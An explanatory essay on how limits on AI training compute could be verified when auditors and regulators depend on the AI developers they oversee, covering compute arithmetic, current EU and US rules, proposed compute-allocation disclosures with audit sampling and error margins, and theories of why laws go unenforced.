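# Verifying limits on AI compute when the verifier depends on the firms it regulates

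## Limits on AI compute and who supplies the evidence

Compute is the processing that AI chips do. A limit on AI compute is a rule or agreement that caps how much compute a developer may use for some purpose, or that forbids training runs above a set size without permission. Over the past decade, developers have made AI systems more capable largely by using more compute, so governments and researchers have looked to compute as a way to control AI. Peter Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a government may set a threshold of training compute above which a developer must report a run, accept monitoring of it, or perhaps abandon it.

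A limit on AI compute depends on someone being able to tell how much compute a developer used and for what. The developer holds most of the evidence, in its job logs, its invoices and its engineers' knowledge. The verifier therefore usually needs the developer's help, and people who study such rules disagree about whether a limit can work when the verifier relies on that help.

### Compute, FLOP and GPU-hours

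A developer uses its chips for training, inference and research. Training sets a model's internal parameters by running the model over a large body of data. Inference is running a finished model to answer users. Research consists of many smaller experiments that show the developer which methods to use in its next large training run. The same chips can do all three, and an operator switches a cluster from one to another by changing its software.

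There are two common units. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform in enormous numbers. A GPU-hour is one chip (a graphics processing unit, or GPU) in use for one hour. To get from one unit to the other, one needs to know how fast the chip is and how busy the software keeps it:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

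Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format usual for training. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations (FLOP) per hour. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that recurs in the law, therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours, or 10,000 chips running for about a month.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, points out that experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, so research can cost as much as a training run while using fewer FLOP. A limit written in FLOP would therefore restrict research less than an equivalent limit written in GPU-hours.

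For the most common type of language model, a verifier can estimate training compute without chip records by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of units of text in the training data, and then by six. But the verifier cannot do this if the developer keeps its parameter count and dataset size secret, as many now do.

### Why regulators favour compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five technical reasons for building verification on compute. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and occupy large buildings, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A government can withhold chips from someone far more easily than an idea that anyone can copy. Compute is also measurable. Finally,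 the supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC of Taiwan, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) adds that a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, and a regulator can verify the figure afterwards. Capability tests have to wait until the model exists. Because frontier runs cost millions of dollars, a rule based on compute also does not affect universities and small companies.

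The case has two weaknesses: compute is only a proxy for risk, and the relation between the two changes over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the systems it was meant to cover. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, found general agreement that thresholds need periodic revision, and some of the researchers it cites want revisions every couple of months.

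The other weakness bears more directly on verification. Physical size and a concentrated supply chain make it easier to learn where chips are, but help much less in learning what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock in May 2026 at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, most of it used by someone other than the leading developers. Spread evenly over that stock, the 7 million GPU-hours of a 10^25 run would take about twenty minutes. Nobody could train a model that way, since the chips sit in separate clusters, but the figure shows how small a forbidden run might be compared with all lawful computing. A census of chips would not find such a run. Finding it requires information about workloads, which the developer has before anyone else.

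### Three kinds of rule

Discussions of "compute limits" often run together three kinds of rule that need quite different evidence.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as notifying an authority or publishing a safety plan. It does not prohibit training above that amount. It requires little evidence, roughly one compute total for each model, and a developer that isn't worried about the duties has little reason to falsify it.

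A cap on training runs forbids any run above a set size, either outright or without permission. Most of the worked-out examples are in draft treaties. Scholefield and her co-authors report thresholds of 10^21 FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), 10^24 (Robert Trager and colleagues) and 10^25 (the campaign group PauseAI), though some of these trigger strict oversight rather than a ban. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban development entirely above 2.5 × 10^25. The total for each declared run is weak evidence of compliance with a cap. The verifier must also check that the firm used no undeclared compute, meaning chips or workloads missing from the records the verifier sees, and that it did not split one large run into several that each look lawful.

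The third kind of limit caps the share of a developer's compute that may go to AI research. The reason is that final training runs are only a small part of what developers spend on research and development, as Epoch AI found at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A cap on single runs would leave most of that activity untouched, including the use of AI systems to automate AI research, which worries many of the people who now argue for pacing (deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of capability). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed something close to a share cap. Under its proposal, once automated research passes a threshold of severe risk, government would give firms incentives to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving customers or to research that makes further automation safer. A binding share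 cap would require more evidence than any other kind of limit. The verifier would need to know the firm's total compute and have a defensible label for every substantial job, but the firm's engineers could describe almost any job as either "research" or "product improvement".

Some advocates of pacing would rather avoid compute limits. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading developers, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he considered a legal limit on the compute that firms devote to expanding capabilities, but preferred a ban on training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he would have an expert agency set the thresholds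 and proposed no threshold values himself. A capability rule also raises a problem of evidence, because the model to be tested is on the firm's servers.

### What firms must report under present law

Current rules are almost all of the first kind. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after meeting that condition or learning that it will. The Act's preamble explains that a firm can know in advance because planning a large training run includes setting compute aside. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. It must also keep technical documentation that states the compute used in training, and show it to the authorities on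 request.

The Commission can do more than review what providers submit. Article 91 allows it to demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access through the provider's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can fine providers that do not comply with these demands. Even with these powers, the procedure normally begins with a number that the provider calculated.

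Two American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models had crossed that threshold by mid-2026.

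SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases such a model. Larger developers, those with over $500 million in yearly revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours and gives oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a similar law that adds yearly audits by independent third parties. SB 53 does not require developers to routinely file the compute figure that determines whether the law applies to them, and they calculate that figure themselves.

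US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations and owners of very large clusters to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

His administration's own contribution is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which he signed with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to four layers of control. Infosecurity Magazine describes the first as internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to models that gain unauthorized access to systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes the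 same assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they reveal. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

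The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. According to the National Law Review, it also lacks penalties, a supervising agency, qualifications for auditors, and any duty to publish the auditors' findings. None of the four layers deals with how much compute a company uses.

As of early December 2026, no binding US or EU law and no international treaty caps the compute that a developer may use for a training run or for AI research. The closest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt all training and modification of systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department has issued safety rules. Shayne Heffernan, in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece hostile to the bill, notes that neither chamber had given it a hearing or a vote by early November. The bill will lapse in January unless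 its sponsors reintroduce it. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, it was still unclear what form the incoming Congress's AI policy would take.

One binding American rule does restrict quantities of compute, but it is an export control aimed at foreign access and does not limit what American developers train at home. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* reports that since November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries more than a set capacity, equal to about 750 H100s. By the arithmetic above, 750 H100s would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

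### The verifier and its four forms of dependence

The regulated firm is the AI developer whose compute use is limited. The verifier is the body that judges whether the firm complied with the limit. It might be a government agency, a private auditor, an international inspectorate or a rival party to an agreement. A verifier is dependent when it needs the firm for data, access, expertise or money.

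Dependence on data means that the verifier gets its facts from the firm. Even outsiders with no official role depend on firms in this way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use, partly from the power capacity those developers disclose. An official verifier would be in much the same position if it relied on a compute report, the periodic statement in which a firm breaks down its compute by use.

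Evaluators need developers' permission to inspect a model. Ben Harack observes in *AI Verification* (2026) that developers generally let evaluators ask a model questions and read its answers, but don't give them access to its training data, algorithms or parameters.

Expertise is even scarcer, because judging whether a job in the logs is a safety test or a capability experiment takes someone who can read the code, and many of the people who can do so work for the developers. Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the US government improve its own ability to understand automated AI research.

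The most familiar form of dependence is financial. The White House accord does not prevent a company from choosing and paying its external auditor, and the National Law Review says that such an auditor is obviously different from one appointed by a public body.

A verifier can depend on a firm in one of these four ways without depending on it in the others, and arguments about "independence" often go wrong by treating the four as one. A public agency with a generous budget, its own engineers and a legal right to enter still relies wholly on the firm's data if every figure it examines comes from the firm's own logging software. An auditor on the firm's payroll might read a sealed power meter that the firm cannot alter, and so depend on the firm for money but hardly at all for the measurement. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, whom Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*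 describes as independent outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems. They would see far more than evaluators usually do, but the company can end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

### Truthful firms and truthful verifiers

The verifier's dependence on the firms it regulates would do no harm if everyone involved had good reason to tell the truth. An arrangement is incentive-compatible when each party, even if purely self-interested, does best by reporting truthfully, given what it expects the others to do.

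For compute limits, the condition has two parts. The firm must do better by reporting its compute honestly than by hiding some, which depends on what it would gain from a hidden run, how likely the verifier is to find out, and what would happen then. The verifier must do better by investigating thoroughly and reporting what it finds than by overlooking violations. Either part can fail while the other holds. A heavy fine gives a firm little reason to be honest if the auditor who could expose it expects to lose a client by doing so. Even when an inspector has every reason to be candid, inspections won't deter the firm from cheating if the agency that receives the findings never acts on them.

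Four bodies of theory bear on when the condition can be met, and they differ on the likely source of failure. Theorists of legal failure focus on the officials who enforce a rule, because even a valid rule can leave conduct unchanged if those officials do not act on it. Theorists of self-enforcing agreements focus on the parties' interests, and expect a limit to last only while each party would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Theorists of regulatory capture focus on the verifier, which they expect to move towards the interests of the firms it oversees. Theorists of incentive design also focus on the verifier, but they attribute its unreliability to how others choose, pay and check it, and so think a better arrangement could correct it.

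## How a firm's compute report is made and checked

A cap on the share of compute that goes to AI research requires a breakdown of everything a developer's chips did, which current reporting laws do not require. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed producing one through verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes regular reports, verified by third-party auditors, that show how a company divides its compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) turned the idea into a procedure.

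Lifland thinks almost any pacing rule short of switching off the chips would need these reports, including rules that never mention compute. For example, a rule might let a company use only models at least several months old for its own AI research. An auditor would have to check that none of the company's internal jobs runs a newer model. The auditor would also have to account for all of the company's chips, because a newer model might be running on the ones left out. Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments.

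### Logging workloads and converting chips

The company starts with a database of all the compute it uses, measured in GPU-hours, with one entry per workload. Dean and Larsen sort workloads into research and development (R&D), external inference for customers, internal inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Every entry gives the type of chip and the time window. An R&D entry also identifies the job's owner, code and datasets. An inference entry gives the account that made the request, the model, the number of tokens (units of text the model processes) and usually a transcript. The company does not keep the text of customers with "zero data retention" agreements, so an auditor has to judge their workloads without reading the text.

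Each R&D entry should also link to the AI agent that started the job, if there was one, and to any further jobs and agents that the job started. These links matter because agents now do so much of the work. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report by Soni, says that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Without the links, an auditor would find many jobs and not know whom to ask about them.

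All of this evidence comes from the company's own software. An auditor could compare it with records kept for other reasons, such as cloud suppliers' invoices or the company's bills to its customers. Customer bills are a fairly good check on external inference, because a company that overstated it would lack the revenue to match. R&D has no such check, because nobody outside the company pays for its experiments.

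The company then has to add up its compute across different chips. The sample database in the proposal lists Nvidia's H100 and GB200, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium2, and an hour on each provides a different amount of compute. Dean and Larsen would convert them all to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. No single conversion ratio is correct, because chips differ in arithmetic speed and memory, and some jobs need more of one than the other.

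The choice of ratio can change the result by several percentage points. Suppose a company has 500,000 H100s serving customers and 500,000 newer chips doing research. If each newer chip counts as two H100s, research takes 67% of the company's compute. If it counts as two and a half, research takes 71%. Dean and Larsen would have the company publish its ratios with the report. This is probably the easiest step to check, since an auditor can look up the manufacturers' specifications and time the same job on both chips.

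### Classifying the work

Next, the company labels each workload as capabilities work or not, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work any compute that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This mainly means running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. They admit that the category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

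Anthropic faced this kind of choice when it reported a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the company took its sample between 13 and 20 July and found that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety work. Soni puts the share at 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Dean and Larsen's rule looks stricter still, because it would count a project that was mostly about safety but helped capabilities a little as capabilities work, while Anthropic's rule would presumably count it as safety work.

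The evidence at this step is the company's own description of each job and the output of a classifier the company runs. An auditor can read the code and datasets, ask the job's owner what it was for, and check whether its results were used in a later model. Nobody could do that for every job, so Dean and Larsen propose that the report describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, drawn in proportion to the compute each one used.

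If a fraction *p* of the compute in the category has the wrong label, the chance that a sample of 30 projects includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − (1 − *p*)^30. That is about 96% when a tenth of the compute has the wrong label, 79% when a twentieth does, and 26% when a hundredth does. If whoever reads the descriptions can recognise capabilities work, a sample of 30 would therefore expose widespread mislabelling in a single report, though rare mislabelling would take several reports to show up.

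### Idle chips and the finished breakdown

Some chips sit idle for part of the period. They may be spares, under repair, or in new racks that the company has not started using. An idle chip generates no workload to log, so the obvious way to estimate idle time is to subtract the logged GPU-hours from the total the whole fleet could have supplied. This only works if the company's list of chips is complete, and any workload missing from the log would look like idle time. An auditor could compare the estimate with delivery dates and repair records, or with physical evidence such as power use.

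Dean and Larsen give two invented breakdowns, one for a company that is not pacing and one for a company that is.

| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

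The second row counts towards capabilities, so the capabilities totals are 66% and 20%. (The 1% is that 20% minus the 19% for R&D.) In the paced example, most of the compute moved out of capabilities research goes to customers, so the company would earn revenue from it.

The unpaced example is fairly close to what is public about Anthropic. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish article relaying Financial Times reporting, says that about 25% of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. If 6% of the rest were safety work, safety would take about 4.5% of the total, compared with 4% in the example. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover the same period, so the match is only rough.

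The two men also posted their text on the AI Futures Project's blog with their names reversed (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They estimate there that a 15% cap on capabilities R&D, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" by about a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their own successors. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent a catastrophe, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

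### Publication

Every two weeks or so, the company would publish a report containing its breakdown, an explanation of how it made the estimate and how the auditor checked it, a list of the discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate.

Dean and Larsen want the report to go through a channel where false statements are punishable. They would start with the safety framework under California's SB 53 and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect the duty to publish to "galvanize a lot of self-verification internally", because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not lying.

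This seems right for one common situation, in which a company's leaders don't know what their research teams are doing with the chips. A board that is liable for the breakdown has a reason to find out, and it can demand answers from staff more easily than an outsider can. The strength of that reason depends on the penalty. But the board would check the company's work against the company's own definitions, and it could sincerely approve a generous definition. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that deception by executives would still be possible, as would conspiracies unknown to the leaders. They also warn that Goodharting, where people satisfy a measure while defeating its purpose, can happen without anyone explicitly lying. To make it harder, they would have the report state outright that the company is not doing certain things, such as misclassifying capabilities work.

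Opinions differ somewhat on whether firms should have to publish their reports, or need to publish them at all. Lifland prefers public reports but thinks they are less necessary than verified records. Larsen and Dean put more weight on public reports, because rivals who can see that a company is pacing may be willing to do the same. Fist and colleagues want developers to tell the public how far they have automated their research, which is closely related information, but recommend against requiring this by law. They would reserve legal duties for matters such as risk management and incident reports.

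### What the auditor has to establish

Lifland divides the auditor's task into checking that the company used the compute the auditor can see for the purposes it stated, and checking that the company has no compute the auditor can't see. A company might label every job in its log correctly but leave a cluster out of the log, or declare every chip it has but misdescribe what half of them do.

Nearly all the evidence for a firm's stated uses of compute is inside the company, so an auditor checking them mainly needs access and skill. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could read a job's code and check whether it matches the stated use. Anthropic says it will have them monitor measures like the ones it published in September.

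A verifier needs evidence from outside the log to check that no compute is hidden, because the log doesn't show what was left out of it. Spending is one source of evidence, since compute is expensive and someone has to pay for it. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires a price. At an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent hour, $10 billion would pay for about 2.3 million chips running all quarter, and at $3 for about 1.5 million. An outsider who has to guess the price could therefore miss several hundred thousand chips.

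Anthropic's contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft would show the price it pays, but as of early November they were not public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, read the largely audited filing that Anthropic made in October before selling shares to the public. They point out that the company had not filed the contracts or disclosed how much it paid each supplier. An auditor with a right to see the contracts could learn much more than the public can. Financial records would still not reveal compute that someone else paid for, so the auditor would also want ways to count chips from outside the firm.

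### Errors, and the 6% estimate

A report can be wrong because of honest error, convenient classification or deliberate omission. Honest errors come from problems such as a broken logging tool, a chip entered twice in the database or a poor conversion ratio. They are as likely to overstate capabilities research as to understate it, and a second set of records will usually expose them. Convenient classification happens when staff repeatedly settle doubtful cases in the company's favour. Each decision may be defensible, but together they bias the report, and an auditor who challenges them has to argue about judgement rather than fact. Deliberate omission leaves compute or workloads out of the report altogether. An auditor cannot find an omission by reading the log more carefully, and so depends on outside records or on someone who knows about it and reports it.

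The UN Scientific Advisory Board says the amount and allocation of compute can be verified today or in the near future. But Dean and Larsen argue that their baseline procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would pressure companies to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

The paper's summary of the argument calls the 6% an "error" but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all of a company's compute, a report that puts capabilities research at 15% would be consistent with a true figure of 21%. If it is a percentage of the capabilities figure itself, the true figure could be no higher than about 16%. It is safer to assume the wider margin.

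The estimate rests on Larsen and Dean's reasoning about what stronger auditing could achieve. VCAD was only a proposal when they published, so there were no such audits to test the number against. They also wrote quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. It seems best to read the 6% as an informed guess about what a good audit might manage, not as a margin that a regulator could already count on.

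### How accurate a cap needs the report to be

The following example is hypothetical. A firm runs one million H100-equivalent chips, so a two-week report covers

1,000,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days = 336 million GPU-hours.

Suppose that the report understates capabilities research by five percentage points, slightly less than the 6% above. Five percent of the total is 16.8 million GPU-hours. At 40% of a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, this comes to

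16.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and it would still exceed the threshold at half the utilisation. A report that is 95% accurate could therefore omit more compute than it takes to train a model in the category the EU regulates most heavily.

A cap on single training runs needs auditors who look at individual jobs, because no plausible breakdown by percentage is exact enough to rule out a forbidden run. Suppose the law forbids any training run above 10^25 FLOP without permission. Such a run needs 7 million GPU-hours, about 2.1% of this firm's compute over two weeks. Even if the whole run fell within one report, the percentages would have to be accurate to within two points to rule it out. Spread over twelve weeks, the run would take up only about a third of a percentage point in each of six reports. The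 problem gets worse as firms grow. You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year. If this firm's fleet grew that fast, after a year the same run would take up only about half a percent of a single report.

Errors matter less under a cap on the share of compute. Under a 15% cap, a five-point error would let the firm do a third more capabilities research than the rule allows. That is a serious breach, but 20% is still far below the 66% in the unpaced example, so most of the slowdown would remain. The same error matters more under a tighter cap. Under the 10% cap that Lifland uses as an illustration, it would let the firm do 50% more capabilities research than the rule allows.

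It also matters whether the errors are random. A firm that reports every two weeks files 26 reports a year. If each is off by about five points in a random direction, the average for the year will be off by only about one point, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reports when their errors are independent (5 ÷ √26 ≈ 1). A year of reports would then be good evidence of whether the firm kept to a share cap, even if no single report was. But if the same staff classify compute by the same generous definition every two weeks, the average will be as wrong as each report, so the accuracy of a share cap depends mostly on classification.

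### The category that is hardest to define

The category under the cap is also the hardest to define, which is a problem for the proposal. Counting GPU-hours is straightforward, and external inference leaves records of paying customers, but honest researchers may disagree about whether an experiment will make models more capable. The AI Futures Project itself predicted in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that a regulator would find it very difficult to draw the line between safety and capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work than the regulator does and most research will probably be a mixture of the two.

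Dean and Larsen propose counting all mixed work as capabilities work. This removes much of the benefit of calling an experiment "safety", and the auditor only has to decide whether a job has any real effect on capabilities. But if most research is mixed, most safety research would count against the cap. A company near its limit would then have to choose between safety experiments and its next model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a similar problem in accounting for the cost of developing a model, and one of its aims is a way of counting that does not discourage responsible risk management.

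The August plan avoided having to draw a line between safety and capabilities research. Companies would spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. A company that did capabilities research in the published portion would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try. An auditor would mostly need to check that the company had published the research. But companies might keep their best code and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the safety research less useful. The group suggested starting the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

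Another way around the problem is to cap all internal research, whatever its purpose. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute as the first of several layers of restriction. The auditor would then only have to distinguish research from serving customers, and billing records help with that. The drawback is that every safety experiment uses up part of the allowance.

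Other proposals restrict or measure the models themselves. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, favours blocking a company's internal use of new models. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a reply by forum users elifland and romeo (2026), judges a compute cap about as good as, or slightly better than, a rule that makes companies use older models for AI research. It says that combining the two would be ideal. Under the older-models rule, someone must still decide what counts as AI research, but not whether it serves safety or capabilities.

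According to Zvi in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a metric that could help with pacing. Perplexity, which doesn't depend on labels, measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means a better model. An auditor could recompute it without reading research logs, but only if the company handed over the right model.

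## The case that such rules fail as law

A legislature could enact any of these limits and AI developers could still carry on as before. Connecticut's law against selling or using contraceptives failed in this way for many years. According to *Laws and Authority* (Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite, 2016), virtually everyone ignored it. Shops sold contraceptives openly, no official intervened, and presumably no jury would have convicted anyone. The law stayed on the books until the Supreme Court overturned it.

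A rule can work as law only if its text makes clear what counts as a breach, someone can detect a breach, and the penalty outweighs what the firm gains. Officials must also judge the firm by what it did and want to act. Pessimists about compute limits can argue that a limit enforced through firms' own reports is weak on all of these conditions, and that fixing one weakness achieves little while the others remain. Four theories of why laws fail, none written with AI in mind, support different parts of this argument.

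### A duty that only the firm can trigger

To compare the theories, suppose that a law requires a developer to notify a regulator within two weeks of a training run passing 10^25 FLOP, and that only the developer can measure the run. The duty resembles the one in Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, but this regulator lacks the European Commission's powers to investigate.

When the duty to notify arises from an event inside the firm, the regulator doesn't know when a notice is missing. If a firm completes a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and tells nobody, the regulator receives nothing, just as it would if the firm had stopped at 0.9 × 10^25 and owed no notice. A tax office, by contrast, can spot a missing return because it knows that the taxpayer exists and owes one every year.

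### What the firm gains by staying silent

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from other uses of his time and resources. Offenders need not have unusual motives; they differ from other people in what they stand to gain or lose. People commit fewer offences when conviction becomes more likely or punishment heavier. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so applying it to an AI developer is only a small extension.

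In the notification case, the chance of conviction is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty (roughly, that chance multiplied by the punishment). The firm should therefore stay silent whenever it gains anything by doing so, but it may not gain much. Sending a letter takes little effort, and a firm that already meets the duties that follow from notification has little to lose by sending one. Hiding a run that a cap forbids, however, could give the firm months of lead over competitors. Under Becker's theory, then, the same weak enforcement could be good enough for a notification duty but useless for a cap, and a good record of notifications would be poor evidence that firms would obey a cap.

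A regulator that detects few violations might try to compensate with severe penalties. In Becker's analysis, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to convict very few of them and punish those few very severely. But Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is extreme. The chance of conviction must also be more than zero, because no fine will deter a firm that is sure it won't be caught.

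The evidence that Becker cites also comes from crimes that are easier to count. Studies of seven felonies in the United States found that both the likelihood of conviction and the severity of punishment reduced offences, and that likelihood usually mattered more. Crimes like burglary and car theft have victims who can report them. Becker measures the likelihood of conviction as convictions divided by offences, but nobody knows the number of offences for secret training runs, so a regulator that convicted two firms in a year could not tell what share of offenders it had caught.

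A change in enforcement would be a better test of Becker's theory than whether firms notify on time when enforcement is weak. Timely notification would not refute the theory, because his model has a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law. But suppose a regulator started making unannounced inspections, or the legislature multiplied the fine by ten, and evidence from former employees later showed that firms had hidden just as many runs as before. If little else had changed, that would be a serious problem for the theory.

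### Who decides what counts as a run

Becker's analysis assumes that everyone knows what the offence is. In *Incomplete Law* (2003), Katharina Pistor, a legal scholar, and Chenggang Xu, an economist, object that the literature he founded implicitly assumes the law to be complete. They call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every potentially harmful action. They think no general law can do this, because it has to cover many people and situations for a long time. A law can be incomplete because it leaves some actions out or because its terms are vague. Making it more specific does not solve the problem, since a very specific law is bound to omit something that matters later. Laws are most incomplete in fields where technology changes quickly.

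Someone therefore has to interpret the law, adapt it to new circumstances and extend it to new cases. Pistor and Xu call the power to do this residual lawmaking power, and ask whether legislatures, courts or regulators should hold it. Courts wait for someone to bring a case, while regulators can monitor, investigate and stop an action on their own initiative, and can write rules before any harm occurs. Pistor and Xu conclude that regulators do better than courts when the law is highly incomplete and the action is easy to standardise and could do a lot of harm to outsiders. They support this with the history of financial markets in England, the United States and Germany, where regulators with the power to write rules and to enforce the law on their own initiative emerged after courts had failed to enforce it effectively.

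The notification duty has a numerical threshold, but whether a firm crosses it can depend on which computation counts. Suppose a firm uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP on its main training run, 2 × 10^24 on a later stage in which the model learns from trial and error, and 2 × 10^24 on having an older model write training text for the new one. The first two total 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the text written by the older model counts too, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the firm must notify. If the statute does not specify what counts, the firm's own staff will decide. If they decide that the total is below the threshold, nobody will review their answer, because the firm will not send a notification.

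In practice, the firm would hold the residual lawmaking power. Pistor and Xu do not consider this, but it follows from their argument. They would expect firms to comply with the clear part of the duty and decide the unclear part in their own favour. They would also expect the unclear part to grow as training methods change.

Pistor and Xu's theory would look wrong if most of the breaches that came to light were plain lies about runs that the statute obviously covered. Clearer rules would not have prevented those lies, and Becker would explain them better. The theory would also look weaker if a regulator was given full power to revise the counting rules and used it, but firms' conduct did not change.

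Pistor and Xu's conditions fit some compute limits better than others. Counting operations is fairly standard, so a threshold or a cap on single runs suits a regulator. Deciding whether an experiment counts as capabilities research is much harder to standardise, and Pistor and Xu prefer courts where actions resist standardisation. Their criteria therefore favour courts for a cap on the share of compute that goes to research. But courts are the institution least able to act in time, because they would hear about a forbidden research programme only after someone had discovered it.

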